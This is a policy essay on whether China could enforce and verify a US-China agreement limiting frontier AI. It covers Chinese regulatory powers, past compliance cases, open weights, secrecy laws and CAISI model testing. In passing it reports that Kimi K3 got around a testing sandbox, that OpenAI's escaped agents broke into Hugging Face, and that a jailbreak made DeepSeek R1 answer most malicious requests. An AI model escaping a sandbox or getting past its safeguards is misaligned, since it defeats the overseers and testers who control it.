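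Beijing can restrict the sale of model weights to foreigners, and officials could order a company to improve its security. But securing weights would be awkward because DeepSeek and its rivals publish theirs, and Wang said in November that the government would keep encouraging open development under a five-year plan that runs to 2030. If Beijing promised to keep the most dangerous weights private, it would have to change national policy before ordering any company to comply.

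Beijing could quickly take a hosted service off the Chinese market by refusing its filing or suspending it. It could probably also make a company stop serving foreigners, as the Manus case suggests. It would have to act on open weights before they are published.

No rule provides for limits on training, though Beijing may have more practical means of imposing them than Washington does. Officials influence which chips companies buy, and planning agencies approve large data centres and their power supply. These controls are crude, because a company with fewer chips can train for longer, and one told to avoid Nvidia can buy from Huawei. A limit would also conflict with the industry's plans. Alibaba said in September that it wanted to build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times.

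### Would Beijing need a new statute?

There is a good argument that Beijing wouldn't need a new law to halt AI training. Under China's law on legislation, a ministry can't normally create new duties for companies by itself, but it can if a State Council decision or order authorizes it. The State Council can also create a temporary licensing requirement by decision when it considers one necessary. If Xi promised Trump a six-month halt to training above some threshold, the State Council could order it, and no court would be likely to suspend the order. Officials might not issue a formal order at all. They summoned Manus's founders before the NDRC had announced any decision.

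Beijing can issue an order more easily than it can enforce one. To enforce it, an agency has to decide which training runs the order covers, measure them, test the models and notice when a company is hiding something. No Chinese agency has a clear mandate to do this for frontier AI. The Cyberspace Administration runs the filing system, the commerce and science ministries are drafting the export controls, and the NDRC is pushing the new legislation and also reviews foreign investment. The industry ministry and the National Data Administration have interests of their own.

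Officials' long practice reviewing chatbot answers doesn't prepare them to test what a model can do, either. A reviewer can read a reply about Chinese history and decide whether it breaks the rules, but finding out whether a model can attack a bank's network requires people who know how to attack networks, secure computers to run the experiments on, and probably access to a version of the model without its safeguards. China has many such specialists at universities, state laboratories and the companies themselves. In 2025 several of its research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is roughly a counterpart to the British and American testing institutes but can't give orders to DeepSeek.

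Beijing needs no new law to give a single instruction to a known company, such as taking one model off the market within a week, and it could probably deliver that instruction as fast as Washington did with Anthropic. A standing limit on every developer would need a regulator. Beijing can create an agency quickly. It announced the National Data Administration in March 2023 and opened it that October. Hiring people who can evaluate a frontier training run would take longer, since DeepSeek and Alibaba want the same people and can pay them more.

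## How well Beijing's orders to companies have held

China's leaders depend on other people to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes failed to do so for years.

### How an order gets lost

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent that has its own interests and knows more about what is going on. An order from Xi to a factory may pass through a ministry, a province, a city and a county. If each level carries out 90% of what it is told (an invented figure), about 66% of the order reaches the factory. Information about the factory's behaviour goes back up through the same offices, which have little reason to report their own failures.

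The political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how China made energy policy in the 1980s and found that authority below the top leaders was badly divided. Ministries and provinces held the same rank, so neither could order the other. They had to bargain, which could stall a project for years. Scholars call this system fragmented authoritarianism.

Chinese agencies also seem somewhat divided on AI policy. In July 2026 the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly even barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In November an official of the state planning agency promised continued support for open development. The two positions can be compatible, but a company that wanted to publish a large model could cite the planning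 agency's promise if the commerce ministry objected.

Local governments also protect local firms. A factory pays taxes and employs people in its county. For decades, the county typically controlled the budget and staff of the environmental bureau that inspected it, so an inspector who closed the factory would have hurt his own employer.

When a problem gets bad enough, China's leaders intervene, and they often go too far. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang 2021) argues that power is concentrated in top leaders who are chronically short of information, so enforcement swings between very lax and very harsh. After Jack Ma's speech in 2020, the regulatory campaign spread within months from finance to social media, ride-hailing and food services, according to HKU Bulletin (2022). Regulators later eased off again. An AI agreement would need the same enforcement in its third year as in its first month,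 and Zhang's account gives Washington reason to doubt that Beijing would provide it.

### Illegal gas from eastern China

CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, the international treaty on such gases, has banned its production since 2010. Emissions should have kept falling, but in 2018 scientists reported that they had been rising for about five years.

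Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded spikes in the gas when polluted air blew over them, while stations outside Asia recorded nothing unusual. The researchers used weather data to simulate how the plumes had travelled, and traced most of the region's increase to Shandong, Hebei and the provinces around them, as they explained in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was 40% to 60% of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

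CFC-11 emissions from eastern China then fell quickly, to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, below the level of about 7,200 before the increase began (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*). The region probably accounted for about 60% of the global decline, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*.

This was most likely a failure of control. Beijing had little to gain from a few foam makers saving money on a banned chemical, and according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, Chinese authorities had already found and closed some illegal plants before the 2019 study came out. But if officials could stop most of the emissions within about a year of the first foreign reports, they could probably have done so earlier had anyone senior cared. The measurements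 in the 2021 study end in 2019, so they can't show whether the enforcement lasted.

Foreign scientists could detect the violation because the gas drifted out of China. Beijing may also have learned something new about its own factories from their measurements. A government that lacks information can gain from foreign monitoring, and Washington could make that argument if Beijing objected to inspections.

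### The pledge against stealing trade secrets

In September 2015, Xi and President Obama each promised that his government wouldn't carry out or knowingly support the hacking of companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The people who had to comply were mostly soldiers, spies and contractors, so the case tests Beijing's control over its security services as much as over business.

At first the pledge seemed to work. The American security company FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions by suspected Chinese groups in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye's full data covered 262 intrusions by 72 groups over about three years. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word.

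The timing undermines that explanation, because FireEye's 2016 report, *Red Line Drawn*, dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. In May 2014, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and researchers were publicly exposing Chinese hacking groups. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and centralising their cyber operations. Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016) reports that these reforms reduced rogue operations, which would mean that some of the earlier theft had been outside Beijing's control. Washington had also threatened sanctions just before the two leaders met. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, thought several of these pressures had contributed, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*.

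FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so its chart would have looked the same whether the hackers had stopped or become more careful. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. A senior American official told Reuters in 2016 that the government wasn't ready to say China was fully complying.

In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long campaign of theft from technology companies, and the deputy attorney general said the campaign violated China's 2015 commitment. According to the indictment, the men worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with China's Ministry of State Security.

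If the ministry ordered the thefts, Beijing broke its promise deliberately. If the contractors stole on their own initiative, or a local office hired them without telling anyone senior, Beijing failed to control its agents. The ministry's involvement makes a deliberate breach more likely. China denied the charges, so it never had to explain what went wrong, and outsiders had no good way to find out.

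### The exports China didn't buy

The Phase One trade deal of January 2020 was much easier to check. China promised to buy $502.4 billion of certain American goods and services, with $227.9 billion in 2020 and $274.5 billion in 2021. It bought $288.8 billion, or 57%, according to The Cattle Range's *China Bought None of the $200 Billion It Promised* (2022). This included none of the extra $200 billion that Trump had advertised.

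Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute, warned within a week of the signing that the targets were unrealistic (Bown 2020, *Unappreciated hazards of the US-China phase one deal*). The promised purchases included services such as tourism, which Beijing couldn't order once the pandemic kept Chinese travelers out of the US. Bown (2022), in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, concluded that governments shouldn't make deals that unforeseen events can make impossible to keep.

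Even allowing for the pandemic, it's unclear how hard Beijing tried to meet the targets. State-owned companies buy much of China's imported energy, which gave the government unusually direct control over those purchases, yet they fell further short of their target than farm purchases did. Disobedience by the companies seems an unlikely reason. Either the energy target was unachievable from the start, or Beijing didn't think meeting it was worth the cost. Public American trade statistics showed the shortfall growing month by month, but that didn't make China buy more.

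### Control over AI companies

Beijing should find AI companies easier to control than foam factories. Frontier developers are few and well known, while an illegal chemical plant can be small and its owner unknown. An official in Beijing could call all the developers' chief executives in a day, without going through provincial, city and county governments. Training is also harder to hide because it takes place in large buildings and depends on a large supply of electricity. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips might draw around 150 megawatts.

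Some of the chips are harder to find. American export controls have created a market for smuggled chips, whose owners have reason to keep them out of official records. This hides them from Washington and could hide them from Beijing too. Chinese companies have also adapted to the controls by training models abroad. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) lists this practice among critics' complaints about the policy. Chinese inspectors have no right to enter a Malaysian data centre. Beijing could order a company to stop using one, and the Manus case suggests that the company would probably obey, but officials would be relying on the company's own account of how it used the chips it rented. The rule that Washington imposed in November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese firms abroad could therefore help to enforce an agreement, because if it works, more Chinese training will take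 place where Beijing can inspect it.

Provincial governments would be a more familiar problem, because they want AI companies for the same reasons that counties wanted factories, and some own shares in these companies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering cheap electricity to data centres that used Chinese chips. A province that had paid to attract a data centre would be slow to report it for training a model above the limit. Local officials also help license exports. In 2020 ByteDance applied to the city of Beijing's commerce bureau for permission to export its technology. For a deal with the United States, the central government would surely make the important decisions itself, but it would still depend on local officials for much of its information.

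The national policy of catching up with the United States makes these enforcement problems worse. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, the interviewer recalls Zhang's view that regulators have gone easy on AI to give Chinese companies an advantage over American and European ones. The companies already feel held back. A Lawfare article reports that basically every AI researcher its writers met in China complained about a shortage of computing power. The CFC-11 case is a poor guide here, because foam was not a national priority. An official who halted a training run at DeepSeek would be slowing down one of the companies most likely to catch OpenAI. Unless the order from the top was very clear, he might reasonably conclude that his superiors didn't want him to enforce it.

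A mutual limit would weaken that excuse, since it would restrict American companies too. But the official would have to believe they were complying, and he'd have less information about that than the leaders who signed the deal.

### Models nobody can recall

To stop CFC-11 emissions from rising, Beijing had to close the plants that made the gas. But open weights can spread without a production site. Once a company has published the file, anyone who has it can easily make another copy, including people in countries where Chinese law doesn't apply.

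Suppose Moonshot publishes a model and officials discover a month later that it is dangerously good at attacking power grids. They can make Moonshot delete the file from its own website and from Chinese download sites, and they can stop Chinese cloud companies from running it. They can also ask foreign sites to remove their copies, and some may agree, especially if Washington asks too. These steps don't affect copies on private servers, or versions that somebody has altered and published under another name. Moonshot can't repair the model remotely either. It can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and people can retrain the old version to remove any safeguards it had.

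A model's size gives some protection. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about one terabyte. That fits on an ordinary portable drive, but running the model takes a server with several expensive chips. This would stop most hobbyists, but not a government or a criminal group that could rent a server.

Chinese companies' models are already capable. Lawfare reports that a joint American and British evaluation found Moonshot's Kimi K3 roughly equivalent to American frontier models from about six months earlier. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, K3 also got around a testing sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute. But the same article gives a good argument for openness. When OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face analysed the attack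 with Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

Beijing has so far thought the benefits of open-weight models worth the risk. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* infers from the release of K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 that officials didn't regard any of them as unacceptably dangerous. Openness has won Chinese companies users around the world, and China presents it as a gift to poorer countries. Still, officials may introduce "tiered governance", with different rules for different levels of risk, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

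The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would ban some AI exports rather than just license them. The ban would cover AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying itself, the analyst Alex Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Like the proposed licences, it wouldn't apply to anything already public, which no order could recall.

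Any agreement on withholding models would therefore cover only future ones. Open models released before it took effect would stay available to everyone, and new releases during the negotiations could make the best of them more dangerous. The US government has the same problem with American companies' open models, but China's leading developers publish much more of their best work.

### What Chinese developers did with their own promises

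In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which belongs to a state research institute. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, and be more transparent, according to the summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the commitments strikingly similar to international ones.

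In July 2025, DeepSeek and other signatories published accounts of how they had carried out the commitments. But an independent review that summer by the research group Concordia AI found that, of 13 leading Chinese developers, nine had published technical reports and only three had given specific safety results. None had reported results on chemical or biological weapons or on loss of control, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025).

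In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much larger count. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models had results available by launch day (The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*). The percentage is a little unfair to the companies because it includes models released before they first promised anything in December 2024. The companies may also have tested privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. But it also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, so the gap Concordia had noticed more than a year earlier remained.

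The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compares the two countries. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, but seven outside experts did the grading, mostly from public information. An overall score of 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

| Developer | Overall score | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
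| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |

None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework of the kind California's SB 53 requires. They got some credit for signing commitments, though one reviewer called these "generic and used only as a reference." Zhipu fairly clearly broke a promise by not publishing a framework, because it had also signed the international commitments in Seoul in May 2024, which required one by the following February. American companies did better on paper, but the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

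Beijing never ordered Chinese companies to publish a framework, so these results don't show that they disobey the state. It did order them to test chatbots for forbidden content and to label AI-generated material, and they generally comply. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited binding Chinese rules on labelling and incident reporting with giving Chinese developers a stronger baseline than Western developers have on some measures. The 2026 edition criticised the Chinese developers for leaving questions of extreme risk entirely to the government.

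Chinese rules restrict how companies disclose software vulnerabilities. Zhipu had kept a public list of vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, and said it included only ones that were already public. The list later disappeared from Zhipu's website, where the company now says that future findings will go through state databases (Colville, *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*).

A pledge from Chinese companies would therefore be worth little in an agreement with Washington without a binding order behind it. China has started drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, told Reuters would be the world's first. Once the standard applies, it should give better evidence than the 2024 promises of whether Beijing can make developers test for dangerous behaviour, provided someone outside the government sees the results.

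## What the other side can see

Even if Washington and Beijing both fully carried out an AI agreement, neither would automatically know that the other had. Each would have to infer it from the other country's rules, company documents, courts and press, and from any models it could obtain. Spies would help, but governments rarely publish intelligence, so it does little to persuade a sceptical public.

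### Rules and company papers

Both countries publish their laws, so either could check within a day whether the other had written the agreed duties into a statute or regulation. The Cyberspace Administration of China also publishes its register of approved AI services, so a foreign official can look up whether a chatbot passed review, but not how well it did.

Orders to individual companies are harder to see. Chinese regulators published nothing when they told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying an Nvidia chip. The US Commerce Department usually keeps its "is informed" letters secret too, and the June letter to Anthropic became public only because it leaked. The US government also keeps its cyber benchmarks classified. A Chinese analyst who read every public American document still couldn't say what a new model has to do to pass, or whether any has failed.

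American developers disclose more than Chinese ones, partly because California's SB 53 requires them to, but the law still lets them keep a lot secret. They may redact parts of their safety frameworks to protect trade secrets or national security. Their incident reports go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary of the reports without company names.

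In the latest counts, SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 3.6% of Chinese models, and Concordia AI found them for three of 13 Chinese developers. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, fits the pattern. The company advertised the model's coding scores but reported nothing on cyberattacks, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office.

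The results that companies do publish can overstate how good their models are. DeepSeek's figures show its V4 model performing about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran other tests, some of them private, and found V4 closer to one released eight months earlier. DeepSeek needn't have faked its figures, since a company can choose to report the benchmarks on which its model does well.

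Chinese institutions provide some outside checks. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a plan for managing frontier risks in 2025, along with test results (AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark since 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part (ChinAI (2026)). Its update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, as ChinAI pointed out, but CAICT widened the benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026 (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026)). Concordia tests models itself and announced in August that several had crossed a key risk threshold (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*). Researchers in China can evidently publish worrying results, at least about models they can access.

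### What a Chinese company may show a foreigner

A Chinese developer that wanted to prove its compliance to Washington would have to get past three laws.

China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, lets officials classify information that affects national security and interests, including scientific, technological and economic information. The revision also protects "work secrets", which is information that government bodies learn or produce in their work that isn't a state secret but would do harm if leaked. An order to DeepSeek to stop a training run could easily qualify as a state secret or a work secret. DeepSeek might then be unable to tell anyone that it had received the order or obeyed it.

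The Anti-Espionage Law used to focus on state secrets and intelligence. Since July 2023 it has also covered other documents and data related to national security and interests, and it doesn't define those interests. If an engineer gave a foreign inspector a training log without permission, both could be charged with spying. A few months before the change took effect, the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that checks companies' backgrounds for investors, and detained five Chinese employees. An independent auditor of AI companies would do fairly similar work.

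Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese authorities' approval. The fine can reach 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and officials can suspend the company's business. Because the article covers only requests from courts and law enforcement, it might not apply to CAISI, which sets standards and runs tests, but it probably applies to the Commerce officials who enforce export controls. The article also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests according to any applicable treaty, so an AI agreement could create an approved route for sharing data.

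All three laws leave the decision with Beijing, which has reversed itself before. For years it cited secrecy to keep American regulators from seeing the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York, including Alibaba. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would have forced those companies off American exchanges. The two governments reached a deal in August 2022, more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December their agency announced that it had received complete access. But training records are more sensitive than audit papers, and Washington may not have a threat as strong as delisting.

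Chinese officials have discussed making it a national security offence to leak proprietary AI technology, according to Reuters reporting cited in China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*.

American law would hinder Chinese inspectors too. If a developer in California showed a Chinese inspector controlled technology, that would count as a deemed export to China, and the Commerce Department could require a licence. An employee who passed trade secrets to Beijing could get up to 15 years in prison for economic espionage, even if the secrets were evidence that the company was breaking an agreement with China.

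### Courts, leaks and legislators

Disputes between American companies and officials reveal a lot. Anthropic's case against the Pentagon put an internal memo and its author's conflict of interest into a public ruling, and one of Anthropic's customers sued over the June export order. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but the reports go to American authorities, so Beijing would learn of the problem only if someone then told the press.

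Congress also publishes things that companies and agencies would rather keep private. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They got documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor, and put some of their findings in a classified annex. In August, Ro Khanna (2026), the select committee's senior Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask why CAISI had, according to press reports, removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies and been blocked from publishing assessments. If the reports are right, Washington is hiding part of the evidence it would need to show Beijing that American models get tested, though Beijing can still read Khanna's letter.

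China has little to match this. Its courts publish far fewer judgments than they did in 2020, and the National People's Congress doesn't publish hostile investigations of ministries. Beijing encourages insiders to report wrongdoing by companies, but only to the government. Going public is riskier. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new coronavirus. Chinese officials might therefore learn of a violation by DeepSeek that Washington never hears about.

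Foreign journalists still find out a good deal about Chinese policy. Months before the commerce ministry published a draft, they reported on its closed-door talks with AI companies about foreign access to Chinese models, as Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* noted. OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips* attributed the news to two people involved. But several companies and agencies knew about those talks, and far fewer people would know if one company were exceeding a limit on training.

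### Testing the finished models

The US government gets its best view of Chinese AI from the models that Chinese companies release for free. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* counts five CAISI reports on them since January 2025. When the weights are public, CAISI can test a model without the developer's help. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It first reproduced Zhipu's published scores on two benchmarks to check that it had set the model up properly.

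To compare models across many tests, CAISI borrows a method from school exams called item response theory. Each model *i* has a capability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model solves the task with probability

σ(θ*ᵢ* - δ*ⱼ*),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI then rescales the capabilities so that 400 points means ten times the odds of success. In May it gave DeepSeek V4 a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260, a gap worth about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

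The table below gives the main findings on DeepSeek's earlier models, from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, and on three later models. The findings on the last model come from a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Model and date of report | Capabilities | Safeguards |
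|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1 | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests; American models answered 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | None reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Overall, similar to an American model six months older; on cyber tasks, to one four months older | Refused most openly malicious cyber questions, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building exploits |
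| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Reached step 17 of 32, on average, in a simulated attack on a company's network; the best American models reached 28.5 | Did not stop the model from attempting attacks |

These tests would help enforce some promises. If China had agreed that its companies wouldn't release models that help build exploits, CAISI could have shown within weeks that GLM-5.2 broke the rule. A numerical limit would cause more arguments, because scores for the same model can differ. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on one exploit-building benchmark, and the joint report later that month gave it 24% on the same benchmark. *Red Lines*, a report from the think tank CNAS, argued for judging Chinese systems by what they can do and not only by how far they are behind American ones. An agreement would need the same approach, because a model that can attack a power grid is dangerous even if an American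 model can do it better.

Beijing would also have reason to distrust the tester. When the first DeepSeek report came out, Lutnick announced that it proved "American AI dominates". CAISI's chart in May showed the gap between the two countries widening, while an independent index showed it fairly steady (The Decoder, *China is falling behind in the AI race, according to a US government benchmark*). When a model's weights are open, any government can check the results by downloading the same file and repeating the test. Britain's institute ran its own tests and found that GLM-5.2 got as far in a simulated attack as an American model less than seven months older (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). Zhou Bowen, who chairs China's working group on AI safety standards, has suggested that countries explore recognising each other's evaluation results (Concordia AI).

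Nobody outside can test a model that its developer keeps to itself. Even a model on sale is harder to study before its weights are published. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) explained that outsiders couldn't run or inspect Kimi K3 themselves between its launch on 16 July and 27 July, when Moonshot planned to publish the weights. The joint test came out between those dates. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the testers ran only some of their cyber evaluations, and their overall cyber score came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

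The weights don't record how the company made them, either. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation in a training run as

6 × parameters × tokens,

where the tokens are the fragments of text that the model trains on. Take an imaginary model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, well below a limit of 10^26. Training it on 170 trillion would take just over 10^26 and break the limit, but the two files would be the same size. The second model would probably be better, but so would one whose engineers had found a more efficient method.

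American officials and Moonshot are already having this kind of dispute. The officials accused the company of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the dates made it unlikely, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot has since released K3's weights (TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), but the weights alone can't prove or disprove the accusation. Better evidence would be in Moonshot's training records or in Anthropic's logs of who sent Fable large numbers of prompts.

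China can see less of American models than Washington can see of Chinese ones. The best American models are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in China. A Chinese tester could use them through a foreign account, but only with the company's safeguards on, whereas CAISI tested American models' capabilities with the outer layer of safeguards off.

Washington could lose its advantage if an agreement worked. If China promised to keep its most dangerous models from spreading and stopped companies from publishing them, everyone would be safer, but CAISI would lose the files it tests.

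### Easier to deliver, harder to confirm

The case that Beijing could deliver compliance more easily than Washington, but would find it harder to prove, goes roughly like this:

1. Chinese developers do what the leadership clearly orders, while American ones can refuse or sue.
2. Foreigners can't see much of what Chinese companies do.
3. Foreigners would find out about an American breach, because Americans sue, leak and investigate each other.
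4. Neither government will restrain its own companies for long on the strength of the other's word.

Chinese companies seem to obey specific orders. Manus separated from Meta within months, and ByteDance closed a popular app when regulators told it to. These cases suggest that the government could make a company withdraw a hosted model, and probably halt a training run that officials know about. They are weaker evidence that it could make a company secure its model weights, which takes years of daily care.

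How much foreigners can see depends on the commitment. Anyone can check whether Alibaba has taken a model off sale. Foreign monitoring stations detected the illegal CFC-11 because the gas blew out to sea, but a training run emits nothing as distinctive. Satellites can detect a data centre and perhaps its heat, but not what its chips are computing. China's secrecy is therefore a serious problem for limits on training and internal use, but a small one for commitments to withdraw models from sale.

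The weakest premise is that an American breach would become public. The June order became public quickly because it angered a company, its customers and some members of Congress. If the White House quietly let a favoured developer exceed a training limit, nobody would have an order to challenge in court. American companies have kept government secrets for years. From 2006, telephone companies handed over their customers' calling records in bulk under secret court orders, and the public didn't see one of those orders until Edward Snowden leaked it in 2013. Rival AI companies would have a motive to expose a breach if they knew about it.

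Whether a government needs proof that the other side is complying depends on what it risks if the other side cheats. Washington would lose little if a few Chinese incident reports were missing, but a country that stopped training frontier models while the other continued might fall behind permanently.

Secrecy also hides compliance. Suppose each government starts out 60% confident that the other is observing a halt to training. Suppose too that a breach would come to light within a year with a probability of 80% in the United States and 20% in China, and that there are no false alarms. All of these numbers are invented. After a year without bad news, Beijing's confidence in the United States would rise to

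0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 88%,

while Washington's confidence in China would rise only to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 65%.

In the earlier trust calculation, which also used invented numbers, a country needed to be at least 67% confident that the other would comply before joining a halt to training was worthwhile. If Washington's confidence were below that level, it would have reason to leave even if China had complied perfectly all year.

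An honest Chinese government would therefore have to volunteer evidence. It could publish its orders to companies, as it already does with its regulations, and let foreign inspectors see some training records under rules like those for audit papers. Both would help, but a company could still prepare a separate set of records for the inspectors and do its real work elsewhere.

Technical verification might fill that gap. Chips with built-in security features, or separate devices attached to them, could report how much computation a training run uses without revealing the model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) found that governments could eventually combine six largely independent methods, some technical and some relying on people such as whistleblowers, but warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Beijing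 would also have to allow the devices into its data centres, and the devices would miss any undeclared smuggled chips.

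## Who could block or widen a deal in each capital

A country's win-set depends on whose consent an agreement needs, and American voters replaced some of those people on 3 November 2026. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, while Trump remains president until January 2029. China's leaders faced no such election, and outsiders know much less about what they want.

### What Trump would accept

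Trump's statements about AI rules vary enough that almost anyone could quote him in support. In September he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as his third attack on calls for AI safety rules in three days. Two weeks later he told Time magazine that his guardrail was the Justice Department, which could go after companies if they "do bad things" (News' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026)).

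Soon after the election, Trump sounded more relaxed about regulating AI. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and seemed open to working on them with Democrats, but he didn't want rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

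Most of these remarks would fit a narrower position. Trump may object only to rules written by an international body and to rules that slow American companies while Chinese ones carry on, in which case he might accept a deal between the two governments with equal limits. But he also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, which equal limits would do, so this reading may be too generous. His faith in prosecutors doesn't help much either, because the Justice Department can charge a company only with breaking an existing law, and exceeding a training limit won't be a crime unless Congress makes it one.

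Trump's consent matters more than anyone else's in Washington because nobody can negotiate in his place. Congress can pass a law over his veto, but it can't make him sign an agreement with Xi.

### Treasury negotiates, Commerce has the powers

Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the talks with China, but Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department has many of the powers needed to carry out a deal, including export licensing and CAISI's model testing.

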